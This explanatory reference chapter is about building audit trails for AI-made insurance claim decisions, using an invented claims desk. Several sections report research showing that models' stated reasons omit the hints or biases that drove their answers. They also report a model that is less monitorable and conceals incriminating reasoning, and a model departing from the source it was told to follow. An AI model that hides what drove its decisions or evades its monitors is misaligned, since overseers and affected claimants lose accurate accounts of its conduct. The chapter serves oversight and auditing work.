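| Nothing in the file shows the kitchen before 3 March | Whole file | Search the file |

The last line is the most useful to the claimant, who may have a dated photograph of the kitchen from Christmas.

In human-checkpoint mode, the software freezes these statements at 10:42 and the routing rule sends the £6,200 claim to reviewer 08. The reviewer reads the statements, looks at the photographs and phones the plumber, who remembers the same stains from a visit in January. The reviewer approves the decision and adds the plumber's account as a separate reason, leaving the model's five statements unchanged.

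Suppose the units were cheaper, so the same claim came to £3,900 and skipped review. The software freezes the same five statements at the same point and releases the letter under the routing rule. This claimant gets an equally full explanation and can challenge it on the same grounds. The record has no account from the plumber, because nobody phoned him, and its review field contains "none".

The two kinds of record can easily come to differ. Reviewers complain that "declined, code 14" is too little to work from, so the engineers add a second call to the model that writes a careful paragraph for the review screen. The other claims keep the old template: "Your claim does not meet the terms of your policy (code 14)." The engineers were fixing a screen that those claims never reach, so 8,000 people a day get a worse explanation without anyone having chosen to give them one.

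The template also makes a faulty flood rule harder to find, because an analyst can no longer search the reasons to find every decline that cites clause 7. A second model call generated the paragraph on the review screen after the decision was made, so the paragraph is a reconstruction that looks like a recorded reason.

### A blind test for equal explanations

As a simple check for this drift, the insurer can give auditors a set of explanations with the mode hidden and ask them to guess which claims a person reviewed. If the explanations are equally good in both modes, the auditors should do no better than chance. This check is a suggestion made for this reference and doesn't come from a published source.

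With 100 explanations from each mode, an auditor who guesses at random will get about 100 of the 200 right, with a score between 86 and 114 about 95% of the time. A score of 130 would be a clear sign that the explanations differ between modes. The insurer should then find out what revealed the mode, which might be length, a stock phrase or a missing reference to the photographs.

The claims themselves can also reveal the mode. Since every claim above £5,000 goes to a reviewer, an auditor who sees a ruined kitchen will guess "reviewed" and usually be right. The insurer can reduce this problem by hiding the amounts and choosing claims close to the limit, say between £4,500 and £5,500. It should also show only the model's frozen text, because a reviewer's added note would reveal that the claim was reviewed. A good result means only that the explanations are alike, since auditors would also score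 no better than chance if every claim got the template.

### Do stated reasons reflect what drove the decision?

Many current models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it correctly describes, in simplified form, the computation that produced the output. The steps must have affected the answer, and the account must be complete and sound. The paper mainly warns that people may trust a chain of thought because it seems to explain the decision persuasively, even when it is unfaithful.

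The best-known experiment comes from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), Chen and colleagues inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice exam questions and looked at cases where a hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful explanations, which left out the hint, tended to be longer than faithful ones, so looking thorough was no sign of faithfulness. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages are out of date.

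Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. He asked each model 498 questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and he counted the hint as an influence in each. Another AI model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

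These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. A second method of judging the same cases gave 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double its earlier result. Young suggests this could be because his hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient, or the hosted model had changed. An insurer can't assume that any of these percentages is the share of its own explanations that are true.

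Models also acknowledged some types of hint more often than others: 79.4% of the time for a hint from a stolen answer key, 53.9% for an expert's opinion and 35.5% for a claim about their own earlier answer. Claims files contain many opinions and earlier answers. A loss adjuster's written comment, such as "looks like old damage", could sway the model, and the recorded reasons might then mention only the photographs.

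Young also compared the reasoning text with the final answer that a user sees. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. He interprets this as models suppressing mention of the hint, although answers to multiple-choice questions may be too short to include it. The desk should keep the reasoning text along with the final answer whenever its supplier provides it. Some products provide only a summary of the reasoning, which the record should label as a summary.

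Exam questions with planted hints differ greatly from insurance claims. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions without hints. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) studied decisions closer to those on insurance claims, including loans, job applications and university admissions. They made pairs of applications that differed in one attribute, such as the applicant's gender, and gave both versions to seven models. If the attribute shifted decisions consistently in one direction, they checked whether the reasoning cited it.

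Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning never cited religion. In the rejection, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while in the approval it decided that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped.

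The effects were small, mostly between two and six percentage points, and the models are older than today's best. Arcuschin and colleagues also warn that an edit may change more than the intended attribute, and that an unmentioned factor is not always improper. Still, an auditor who read only the rejected application would have found a sensible reason based on a correct figure. To see the problem, the auditor would have had to compare the application with its paired version.

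A model may also depart from the document it is supposed to apply. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classified the reasoning texts of three models instructed to stay faithful to a source. In 65.1% of Claude's texts, the reasoning argued that the source was misinformation, and the output then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it, while 81.3% of DeepSeek-V3's texts were faithful. These figures cover only what the paper calls opposing sources, so they are a poor guide to ordinary insurance clauses. They are still another reason for the desk to keep its prompts, because Claude's reasoning looked responsible to anyone who had not read the original instruction.

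Other evidence is more favourable. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which reasoning tended to be faithful when a model needed it to do the task, although other work found that models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour. The explanations helped for every model in the study, removing between 11.0% and 36.5% of the prediction errors. Explanations unconnected to the model's behaviour could not have done this, though most of the errors remained.

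A newer model's reasoning text is not necessarily more reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September, disclosed that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect what a model is doing, here from its chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as calling the drop a "substantial decrease". Astra had more control over its reasoning text and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI based the finding largely on tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. It also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. An upgrade can therefore improve a claims desk's decisions but make the recorded reasons weaker evidence, so the desk has to test the reasons again with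 each new model.

### Why running the claim again is unreliable

If the recorded reasons may be unfaithful, the insurer might prefer to wait for a complaint and then investigate the model directly. This can work surprisingly well. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated investigator that edits a prompt, collects new responses and measures how often a behaviour recurs. In one case, a model misstated the range of a small program's random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. The error fell to 1 in 30 when the investigator renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which showed that the original names had caused the error.

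The desk could use this method on the kitchen claim by removing the loss adjuster's note and counting how many of 30 new runs still end in a decline. A full investigation costs roughly $1 to $2, which is cheap for a serious complaint, but investigating 10,000 claims a day would cost $10,000 to $20,000 daily. The results of the edits are solid evidence of how the model behaves. The investigator's explanation of those results is less reliable, and Karvonen and colleagues say that many of their own compelling explanations are probably partly wrong.

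Quicker methods fared worse in the same study. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help an AI agent predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. Models also did not seem to have special insight into their own behaviour, since a model trained to predict its own responses did no better than a different model trained on the same examples. Karvonen and colleagues ran this comparison on only two small models, but the result is a reason not to rely on a model's explanation, given six weeks later, of why it declined a claim.

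All these methods need the original model, which the insurer may no longer have. A supplier can withdraw model 5.2 or update it without changing its name. Young gives such an update as one possible explanation for DeepSeek-R1's changed score. The data may also have changed. By the time the kitchen claimant complains, flood policy 10 may have replaced policy 9 and the weather service may have corrected its rainfall figures. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, log the version of every document collection so that a later run can use the same text as the original.

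The same model can produce different outputs from the same data, even when its temperature is set to zero. Engineers often use this setting, which should make the output repeatable because the model always chooses the most probable next token (a word or part of one). In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported giving one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

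The texts differ because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes with demand. Different batch sizes make the chips add numbers in a different order. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may change too. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

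That example also shows that 80 different texts are not necessarily 80 different answers, since both versions of the birthplace are correct. The same caution applies to Khatchadourian and Franco's tests on financial tasks, which counted any change in wording as a difference. At temperature zero, two small models gave identical output every time, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B was consistent in only 12.5% of runs. With 16 runs per condition, the true rate could be from 3.5% to 36%. Khatchadourian and Franco both work for IBM, which makes one of the two small models that scored 100%. Even a change in wording is awkward, though, if an insurer declines a claim and later presents the new text as its original reason.

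A firm that runs a model on its own servers can remove the variation. Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 identical texts using software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. In a separate speed test, its improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. The firm would also have to keep the same chips and software versions, since these can affect the numbers. Customers of a hosted model usually can't control its chips or software.

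PromptQL, which sells software with such a trail, distinguishes between reproducing a decision and reproducing the record of it. Some systems can reproduce a decision, so an outsider who reruns the computation gets the same result. Most can reproduce only the record, which is enough to show what happened but not that it would happen again. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a safety analysis tool that likewise relies on fingerprints of what it sent to the model and what came back, with no guarantee of identical output. An insurer should not promise identical output either. But it should not follow PromptQL's advice to store only a fingerprint of the reasoning, because a claimant could not read the reasoning from it.

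### What an unfaithful reason is still good for

A reason can be unfaithful and still be useful if it contains claims that someone can check against the recorded basis. The statement "photographs 2 and 5 show dried stains beneath the units" is true or false regardless of how the model reached its decision. If the photographs show a dry, clean floor, the insurer has found an error and should pay. If the stains are there and clause 7 excludes them, the insurer can defend the decision using the file, even if the model actually based it on the loss adjuster's note.

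This is why each statement in the desk's format points to its evidence. LEDGER similarly links an AI agent's final conclusion to the files, actions and checks that support it, so that a reviewer can work backwards. Kim and colleagues demonstrate it on two examples, a data analysis and a programming task. Because an AI agent draws the links, a reviewer still has to open the evidence. At the desk, software can check the simplest statements before release, such as whether clause 7 exists in policy 9 and whether the date matches the form, and hold any claim that fails, in either mode. "The claim does not meet our criteria" gives software and auditors nothing to check, so the desk should not accept it as a reason.

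Checking a reason can show whether a decision was justified, which is what most complaints are about, but it cannot show that the insurer would have decided the same way for someone with a different name or religion. In the two loan applications, both decisions rested on the correct debt ratio, so both would have passed a check of the facts. To test for such differences, the desk has to compare decisions, using changed copies of past claims as Arcuschin and colleagues did with loans. It can run several hundred such pairs before it adopts a new model, and store the results with the model's version number.

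## Human review as a recorded event

When a person reviews a claim at the invented claims desk, the model's reasons explain only part of the decision, so the desk also has to record what the reviewer saw and did. The record of the flooded kitchen refers to review event R-903 for these details. If R-903 contained only "approved by reviewer 08 at 11:15", it would show that somebody using reviewer 08's login pressed a button, but not what they had read first.

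### What the review event contains

OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance for software, asks for a little more. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), its standard for AI systems requires audit logs of certain security-critical actions to include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome of the decision. An auditor could then tell who approved declining a £6,200 claim, but not what that person had in front of them. A fuller version of R-903 looks like this:

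| Field | Kitchen claim, R-903 | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Content shown | Draft letter, the model's five statements, flood clause 7, six photographs, on screen version 12 | What the reviewer could have known |
| Content opened | Clause 7; photographs 2 and 5, enlarged | What the reviewer probably looked at |
| Fingerprint | One string computed from all the content shown | Whether the letter that went out is the one approved |
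| Reviewer | Reviewer 08, personal login | Who made the decision |
| Authority | Property claims up to £10,000, checked at 11:15 | Whether that person was entitled to make it |
| Time open | 11:03:20 to 11:15:39 | How long the reviewer had |
| Edits | None | Whether the final decision differs from the proposal |
| Decision | Approve the decline | What the software should do next |
| Reason | Plumber saw the same stains in January | What the reviewer added to the model's reasons |
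| Conditions | This letter only; lapses at 17:00 or if a new document arrives | When the approval stops being valid |

Storing the content is hard because reviewers see a screen, which may differ from the file. If version 12 of the review screen cuts off long clauses after ten lines, the reviewer may never have seen the exclusion. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, a preprint on human approvals in AI workflows, therefore store the evidence with the version of the software that displayed it. They acknowledge that this can't recover anything the reviewer saw elsewhere. The call to the plumber is in the record only because the reviewer wrote it down, so the screen needs a box for outside information and reviewers need time to fill it in.

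Logs can also fail to identify the reviewer. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a firm that added a logging tool to its AI product and found that the logs identified the client organisation but not the person who checked the result. Fixing this would have meant changing both the login system and the logs, and might have raised privacy concerns. The same problem arises when four reviewers share one login. The log should also record each reviewer's authority at the time of the review, since a limit of £10,000 in March may be £25,000 by June.

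If the reviewer edits the proposal, Bindschaedler and colleagues keep fingerprints of the original, the change and the result. Software can apply the change to the original and confirm that it produces the result. Without the first two, an auditor who finds a payment of £4,800 can't tell whether the model proposed that amount or the reviewer reduced it from £6,200.

### When the item changes after approval

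Suppose that at 14:05 a reviewer approves a payment of £7,400 for a burst pipe. Two minutes later a revised repair estimate arrives, and the AI system runs again, raising the payment to £9,100. The payment step uses the latest figure and sends £9,100. The trail contains a genuine approval followed by a payment, but nobody approved that amount. The same problem would arise if the bank account changed between approval and payment, and a fraudster would have good reason to change it.

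The remedy is to make the dispatch point compute the fingerprint again from whatever it is about to send, and compare it with the one in the review event. If they differ, the claim goes back to a reviewer. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that an ordinary log can't prevent this failure, because the software doesn't have to consult the log before it acts. In their design, the component that holds the credentials for the outside action refuses to use them unless four conditions hold. In the desk's terms:

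1. The claim passed through the kind of review that its route requires.
2. The reviewer decided under the same policy version, and the same state of the records, that the software fixed when the transaction began.
3. The letter or payment matches the fingerprint in the approval.
4. If the approval relies on an earlier decision or an automatic rule, the claim meets the conditions for that.

The evidence for the design is still thin. Its checker for the first condition gave the right answer on 999 artificial workflow plans, but the researchers wrote both the plans and the faults. They also rebuilt 252,386 items from public data on code changes, translations and writing suggestions, and every one matched its stored fingerprint. This shows that such records are feasible, but the researchers haven't compared the design with an approval system in real use. They also say that a valid approval doesn't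 establish that the reviewer was right.

A desk would also have to decide how much of the letter the fingerprint should cover. If it covers every character, changing only the date voids the approval, but if it leaves out too much, a changed bank account goes undetected. The desk could keep the full fingerprint as evidence and, before dispatch, check a second one computed only from the amount, payee, decision and reasons.

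An approval reused for a similar claim may not match what a reviewer would decide. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested reuse on their public data by applying an earlier decision to any later case that matched it on chosen features. For code changes, this would have avoided only 0.9% of reviews. For writing suggestions it would have avoided 72.0%, but in about 38% of those cases the person had decided differently. Their design requires a new record for each reuse, with a pointer to the original decision. A claim released this way still goes out in autonomous mode, so its review field should contain "none".

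### When the decision does not control the action

Even an approval of exactly the right content is useful only if the software carries it out. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether software does this in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, a preprint from November. They separate two obligations. The first, refusal safety, means that no action the person refused may happen after the refusal, even if the system later reverses the action. The second requires the system to complete every approved action within a set number of steps, provided the action is still possible and its conditions still hold. At any moment, the pending work consists of the actions that the latest decision authorises, minus those already done.

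A system that does nothing satisfies the first obligation but fails the second, so Deng and colleagues ran each case twice from the same starting state, once with "Approve" and once with "Reject". They checked the resulting business data directly instead of using another AI model to judge the results.

The first test gave GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 the same 100 customer-service cases, such as cancelling an order or changing an address. None of the 300 refusals led to the refused action. Of the 300 approvals, 293 led to the approved action and seven remained unfinished, four with GPT-6.1-Sol and three with Claude Haiku 5.5. In one of the seven, the model had approval to cancel two orders but cancelled only the first and then asked again about the second. At least one of the seven is defensible, because the model had found a price difference and sought the customer's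 confirmation. In 3,300 further runs with approvals only, 68 (about 2%) remained unfinished.

Restating exactly what the person had approved coincided with an increase in GPT-6.1-Sol's completions from 142 to 150 out of 150 on the same tasks. The improvement came from only three of the 30 tasks, so it could be chance. The other two models showed no clear gain.

The frameworks that developers use to run agents did worse. In CrewAI, the software recorded the approval but, after certain pauses in workflows with parallel branches or routing steps, never rescheduled the approved step. It failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions, though it blocked all 672 refused ones. The business data and the approval both survived the pause, so an auditor reading the approval log would have found nothing wrong. When Deng and colleagues repaired a copy of the framework's code, all 672 approved actions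 went through. The 672 runs repeat 37 distinct actions under different conditions, so a typical CrewAI user should not expect half of approved actions to fail.

Google's Agent Development Kit had a narrower fault. When a person approved two cancellations and the software returned both answers together, only one cancellation went ahead. This happened in all three tasks and with every model. Both cancellations went ahead when the answers came back separately.

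Other approvals took effect when they should have lapsed. In tests on a framework called Agno, a person approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then reduced the balance, but the transfer still went out in all four runs with each model. In a second test, the person withdrew one transfer and approved a different one. The software made the withdrawn transfer before it processed the new instruction, again in four runs per model. A fingerprint would not have caught the first fault, because the transfer hadn't changed. When the dispatch point releases an action, it has to check that the approval's conditions still hold and that no later decision has replaced it.

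Finally, Deng and colleagues examined public workflows for n8n, a tool for connecting applications and automating tasks. They selected 100 workflows with approval steps and could make a fair comparison in 59. "Reject" stopped the action in 55 of these, but the action went ahead in the other four. Three of the four didn't check the person's answer before sending a customer a response, queuing a video for production or publishing a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch wrote "Approved" in the status field. All four would pass an inspection that only checks whether a workflow has an approval step.

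Four out of 59 is 6.8% (95% interval 2.7% to 16.2%), but Deng and colleagues warn against using any of their figures to estimate how common these faults are in practice. They chose cases likely to cause trouble, and every effect took place in copies or intercepted services. Still, the faults are ordinary programming mistakes, and at each affected place the approval log alone would show nothing wrong.

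A trail therefore has to link the decision to the release, and the release to what happened outside the system. The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), an Internet-Draft like Sharif's, likewise requires audits of AI agents to link approvals and other human instructions to the resulting system actions. The claims desk can extend its nightly check against the bank's list of payments to cover reviewers' decisions and the print service's letters.

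| Reviewer's decision | Release entry | Effect outside | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve payment | None | None | The claim got stuck after the review |
| Approve payment | Present | None | The bank or its connection failed |
| Approve payment | Present | Different amount or account | The item changed after approval |
| Reject payment | None | Payment | Something bypassed the dispatch point |
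| Reject payment | Present | Payment | The release step never checked the decision |

People are likely to overlook approved claims that are never paid, because the customer may just assume that the insurer is slow. An insurer that pays a rejected claim loses money, so it has a reason to investigate.

### Does a recorded approval show judgement?

A trail can link all these parts correctly and still describe a review in which nobody thought about the claim. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) holds that when a person approves or rejects an action and the system logs the decision, this is precisely the "meaningful human oversight" that EU law envisions. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) holds that a log can satisfy a duty to keep records and still fail to show that effective oversight was possible. Leaving aside the legal test of meaningful involvement, the second view fits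 the evidence better.

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PXDX at the American health insurer Cigna, which checked whether the test or treatment in each claim was on a list the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the system marked the claim for denial and sent it to one of Cigna's doctors. Company documents showed that doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials at a time. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in those two months, which would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

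Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that doctors could reject cases without examining them. It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and stressed that patients had already received their care by the time of the review, but it declined to answer detailed questions. Members later sued, according to The Hospitalist, and Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable".

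PXDX was a fixed list more than a decade old and used no modern AI, but it poses the same record-keeping problem. Every denial had a doctor's signature, so a simple log would place all 300,000 in human-checkpoint mode. If the former employees are right that nobody opened the files, the claims were really handled in autonomous mode. The fields for content opened and time open are meant to show this difference. Journalists could see it at Cigna only because the company sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many cases they had cleared.

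Complaints would not have revealed it either. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial. One patient who did appeal was a doctor, whose $350 blood test Cigna had called medically unnecessary. An independent reviewer found in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

Reviewers who do open the file can still defer too readily to the machine, a tendency researchers call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 46%. The experiment was small and artificial, but the participants were trained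 specialists who looked at the images themselves, so the time they spent would have looked normal in a log.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and drew a stronger conclusion, that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies then do harm, because they make a faulty algorithm look safe and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to the people assigned to oversee it. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. Green writes about governments, but an insurer's reviewers are in much the same position. Review can still be useful, but his argument puts the burden on the organisation to show, with more than signatures, that its reviewers catch mistakes.

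Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, has reached a milder version of this position. On 19 October 2026, it published a paper on good practice in AI, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) describes as 20 brief case studies with illustrative examples and no new requirements. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports the FCA's warning that adding human review doesn't automatically reduce risk. Firms can rely on it too heavily and take false comfort from it, and it can become a box-ticking exercise. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA also suggests that a firm that depends on people stepping in should consider whether the model, or the way the firm uses it, needs to change. If the desk's reviewers correct the same misreading of the flood clause forty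 times a week, the engineers should fix the cause, and they need the reviewers' recorded reasons to find it.

### Measuring whether reviewers exercise judgement

The desk can look for three signs of judgement in its review events: how long reviewers take, how often they overrule the model, and whether they notice errors the desk has planted.

Review time is the easiest measure to collect. An average can hide rushed reviews, since a reviewer who spends ten seconds on half the claims and nearly six minutes on the rest averages three minutes. The desk should look at the whole spread, especially decisions that took less time than anyone would need to read the file. A very short time can show that no real review took place, but a long one proves little because the reviewer may have left the claim open while away.

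The override rate is the share of proposals that reviewers change or reject. Suppose reviewers at the invented desk override 20 of the day's 2,000 proposals, or 1%. This could mean that the model is right 99% of the time, or that it is wrong far more often and reviewers rarely notice. Users of coding agents also approve most of the agents' requests, and their approval rates are just as hard to interpret.

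Planted errors help distinguish between the two explanations. The desk takes a claim whose correct answer it knows, attaches a wrong proposal, and puts it in the ordinary queue. If reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors, the catch rate is 75%. If they catch real errors at the same rate, and all 20 overrides were right, the model made about 27 mistakes that day and reviewers missed about seven. With only 40 tests, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 86%, so reviewers could have missed between three and 13 mistakes.

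Forty tests among 14 reviewers is about three each, far too few to judge anyone individually. The assumption of equal difficulty is also weak, because a wrong policy number is much easier to spot than a misread clause, and whoever plants the errors will tend to choose ones they can think of. The desk can improve the tests by planting mistakes the model has actually made. It also has to make sure that a test claim is never sent out. The software should mark each test claim in an entry that reviewers can't see, and the dispatch point should block anything with that mark.

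### Gaming and surveillance

Timing people changes how they work. A later ProPublica report on Cigna, reposted by PNHP, an organisation of American doctors, describes dashboards from early 2022 that gave a handling time of four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance and four and a half for a decision about discharge from hospital. A former medical director recalled colleagues telling her that they couldn't do these cases well in four minutes.

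Here the company set a maximum review time, which pushed reviewers towards the carelessness that measuring time could have revealed. A minimum time would be better for customers but easy to cheat. Reviewers would open a claim, wait out the two minutes and approve it. Override quotas would be even worse, since a reviewer short of the target could reject a few sound proposals, which would harm customers.

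The objection about surveillance is also serious, because a log of each photograph a person enlarges, kept for years, is an intimate record of their working day. The desk can limit the intrusion by recording only what happens inside the claim, showing managers figures for teams instead of individuals, and keeping review times out of pay and performance ratings. Auditors would need the individual events only when they investigate a particular decision.

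Reviewers also benefit from a detailed record. Suppose the insurer did give every claim a 36-second review, and one of those decisions turns out to be wrong. If the record contains only a name and a time, the person who approved the decision gets the blame. Adding the length of the queue and the time available would show that management left no time to read the file. Dropping the time field would protect reviewers from being watched, but it would also remove that defence.

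### Recording who held the decision

A single review event describes one person looking at one proposal, but real cases often pass between several people. The reviewer of the kitchen claim might ask a supervisor whether clause 7 applies, then go on leave and pass the case to a colleague, who approves the letter because the supervisor seemed to agree. The trail would contain only the approval from the colleague, who knew the least about the case.

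*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, presented in 2026 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions miss failures of this sort. It proposes a minimum schema for recording how people and AI systems work together on high-risk decisions. The schema covers transfers of authority, moments when someone exercised oversight, attempts to repair a misunderstanding, signs that the person and the system understood the facts the same way, and who owned the final decision. At the claims desk, the log would record each handover of the kitchen claim, and the colleague would have to accept ownership before approving anything. The log would also record whether the supervisor's answer was advice or a decision.

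The schema also records both the AI system's intended role and its observed role. An insurer may describe its model as an adviser to human reviewers, but if the reviewers accept 99% of its proposals and miss most planted errors, the model is making the decisions. Cigna's software was officially there to flag mismatches, and a record of its observed role would have been awkward for the company.

The paper illustrates the schema with an artificial hiring process and the case of *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares. Neither example shows how the schema would work over thousands of cases a day. Busy reviewers won't fill in six more fields by hand, so the software would have to create most of the entries from logins, reassignments and messages sent inside the claim. A conversation in person would still go unrecorded unless one of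 the two people wrote it down.

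## Recording and checking decisions that no one reviewed

When the invented claims desk pays the £240 windscreen claim, nobody has looked at it. The decisions that allowed the payment were still made by people, but earlier and for thousands of claims at once. Someone approved model 5.2, someone chose which glass claims could skip review, and someone accepted that the system would get a few of them wrong. The claim's record has to let an auditor trace each of those people. The desk also has to check some of the claims afterwards, because an approval from March is no evidence of how well the system decides in June.

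### The approvals behind an unreviewed release

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) treats these earlier decisions as events in their own right, stored in the same trail as the technical entries so that they don't end up in emails and meeting notes. It defines three types. An approval authorises something, such as a dataset or a new model version. A risk waiver permits a departure from a standard control for a limited time or within a limited scope. An attestation is a statement that somebody vouches for, such as that a test was complete. Each event includes its owner, the rationale or statement, the systems it applies to, any limits, and references to supporting documents.

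The events behind the windscreen claim might look like this:

| Event | What it permits or states | Owner | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval A-17 | Model 5.2 may decide home and motor claims | Head of claims | This model version only |
| Approval A-31 | Rule 3, version 7: glass claims up to £300 with a valid invoice skip review | Claims manager | Until 30 September |
| Approval A-32 | Up to 2% of unreviewed decisions may be wrong | Risk director | Until the next quarterly review |
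| Waiver V-4 | Rule 3 may cover vans before the test on van windscreens is complete | Risk director | At most 200 claims a day, until 30 June |
| Attestation T-12 | The test of rule 3 used 1,200 past glass claims, drawn at random | Lead analyst | Claims from 2025 only |

The claim's own record can stay short, because an auditor can use "Rule 3, version 7" to find all five events. The version number is essential because an auditor in December who saw only "Rule 3" might find version 9 and blame the manager who approved that version.

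People tend to neglect the rationale. "Approved, low risk" doesn't tell an auditor why the risk was considered low. A better rationale for A-31 would state how many glass claims reviewers had checked before the change and how often they had corrected the model. The 2% in A-32 is useful because the later audit can test it.

Approvals and waivers also expire, so the dispatch point must check that they are still in force. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a stricter profile of their scheme for high-risk uses, in which nobody can complete a deployment without an approval that covers it. The desk can apply the same condition to every release. When waiver V-4 lapses on 30 June, reviewers will get up to 200 van claims a day, which is up to ten extra hours of daily work. If nobody has planned for those hours, the risk director will probably renew the waiver without reading it.

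The scheme covers a model's life cycle, from the choice of a base model through adaptation and testing to deployment and monitoring. It can also log each request and response, mostly as metadata and fingerprints. But its core fields identify the model, the dataset and the deployment, not an individual claim. Ojewale and colleagues ask organisations to link a model's outputs to the decisions they influence, but don't specify what that record should contain. An insurer that adopted only their scheme could show who approved rule 3 but not which claims had gone out under it, so it also needs the decision records, with the same identifiers in both. The evidence for the scheme is limited to a small open-source library and two hypothetical cases, at a bank and a health system. Nobody has yet shown that it helps investigators in a working organisation.

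### A classifier in place of the approver

The AI company Anthropic has moved a very large number of approvals from people to software in its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent used to ask its user before running most commands. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews the actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change for new sessions on several plans from 14 August, and by November auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Actions that the classifier allows run without human review.

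The software first applies fixed rules set by the user or the organisation, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a person's approval. A firm can keep human review for chosen actions, such as publishing code. Most read-only actions and edits inside the project's folder then go ahead without further checks. According to Anthropic, nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which blocks actions that are destructive or exceed what the user asked for. If the classifier produces no verdict, the software denies the action. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, the software goes back to asking the user.

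Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that sees the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because an agent could argue persuasively for a bad action and the classifier might accept the argument. A claims desk that uses a second model to check decisions could similarly have that model decide from the file before it sees the first model's reasons.

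According to Anthropic's October documentation for Claude Code, a firm can export a log entry for each permission decision, containing the decision and its source. If a user answers a prompt, the source identifies that answer. If the software decides by itself, the source is usually "config", which can mean a settings rule, the active mode, an earlier permission for the session or a tool that is always safe. An auditor cannot tell from the entry which of these applied, and so cannot trace the decision to a rule or to the person who wrote it.

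The user labels can also be misleading. In an interactive session, a later action that matches an earlier approval gets the source "config". In a session run by another program, it keeps the label of the original approval, although nobody looked at the later action, so counting those labels would overstate how much people had reviewed. The log also has a separate entry for each change of mode, with the old and new modes. An analyst would need these entries to work out which mode was in effect for each action.

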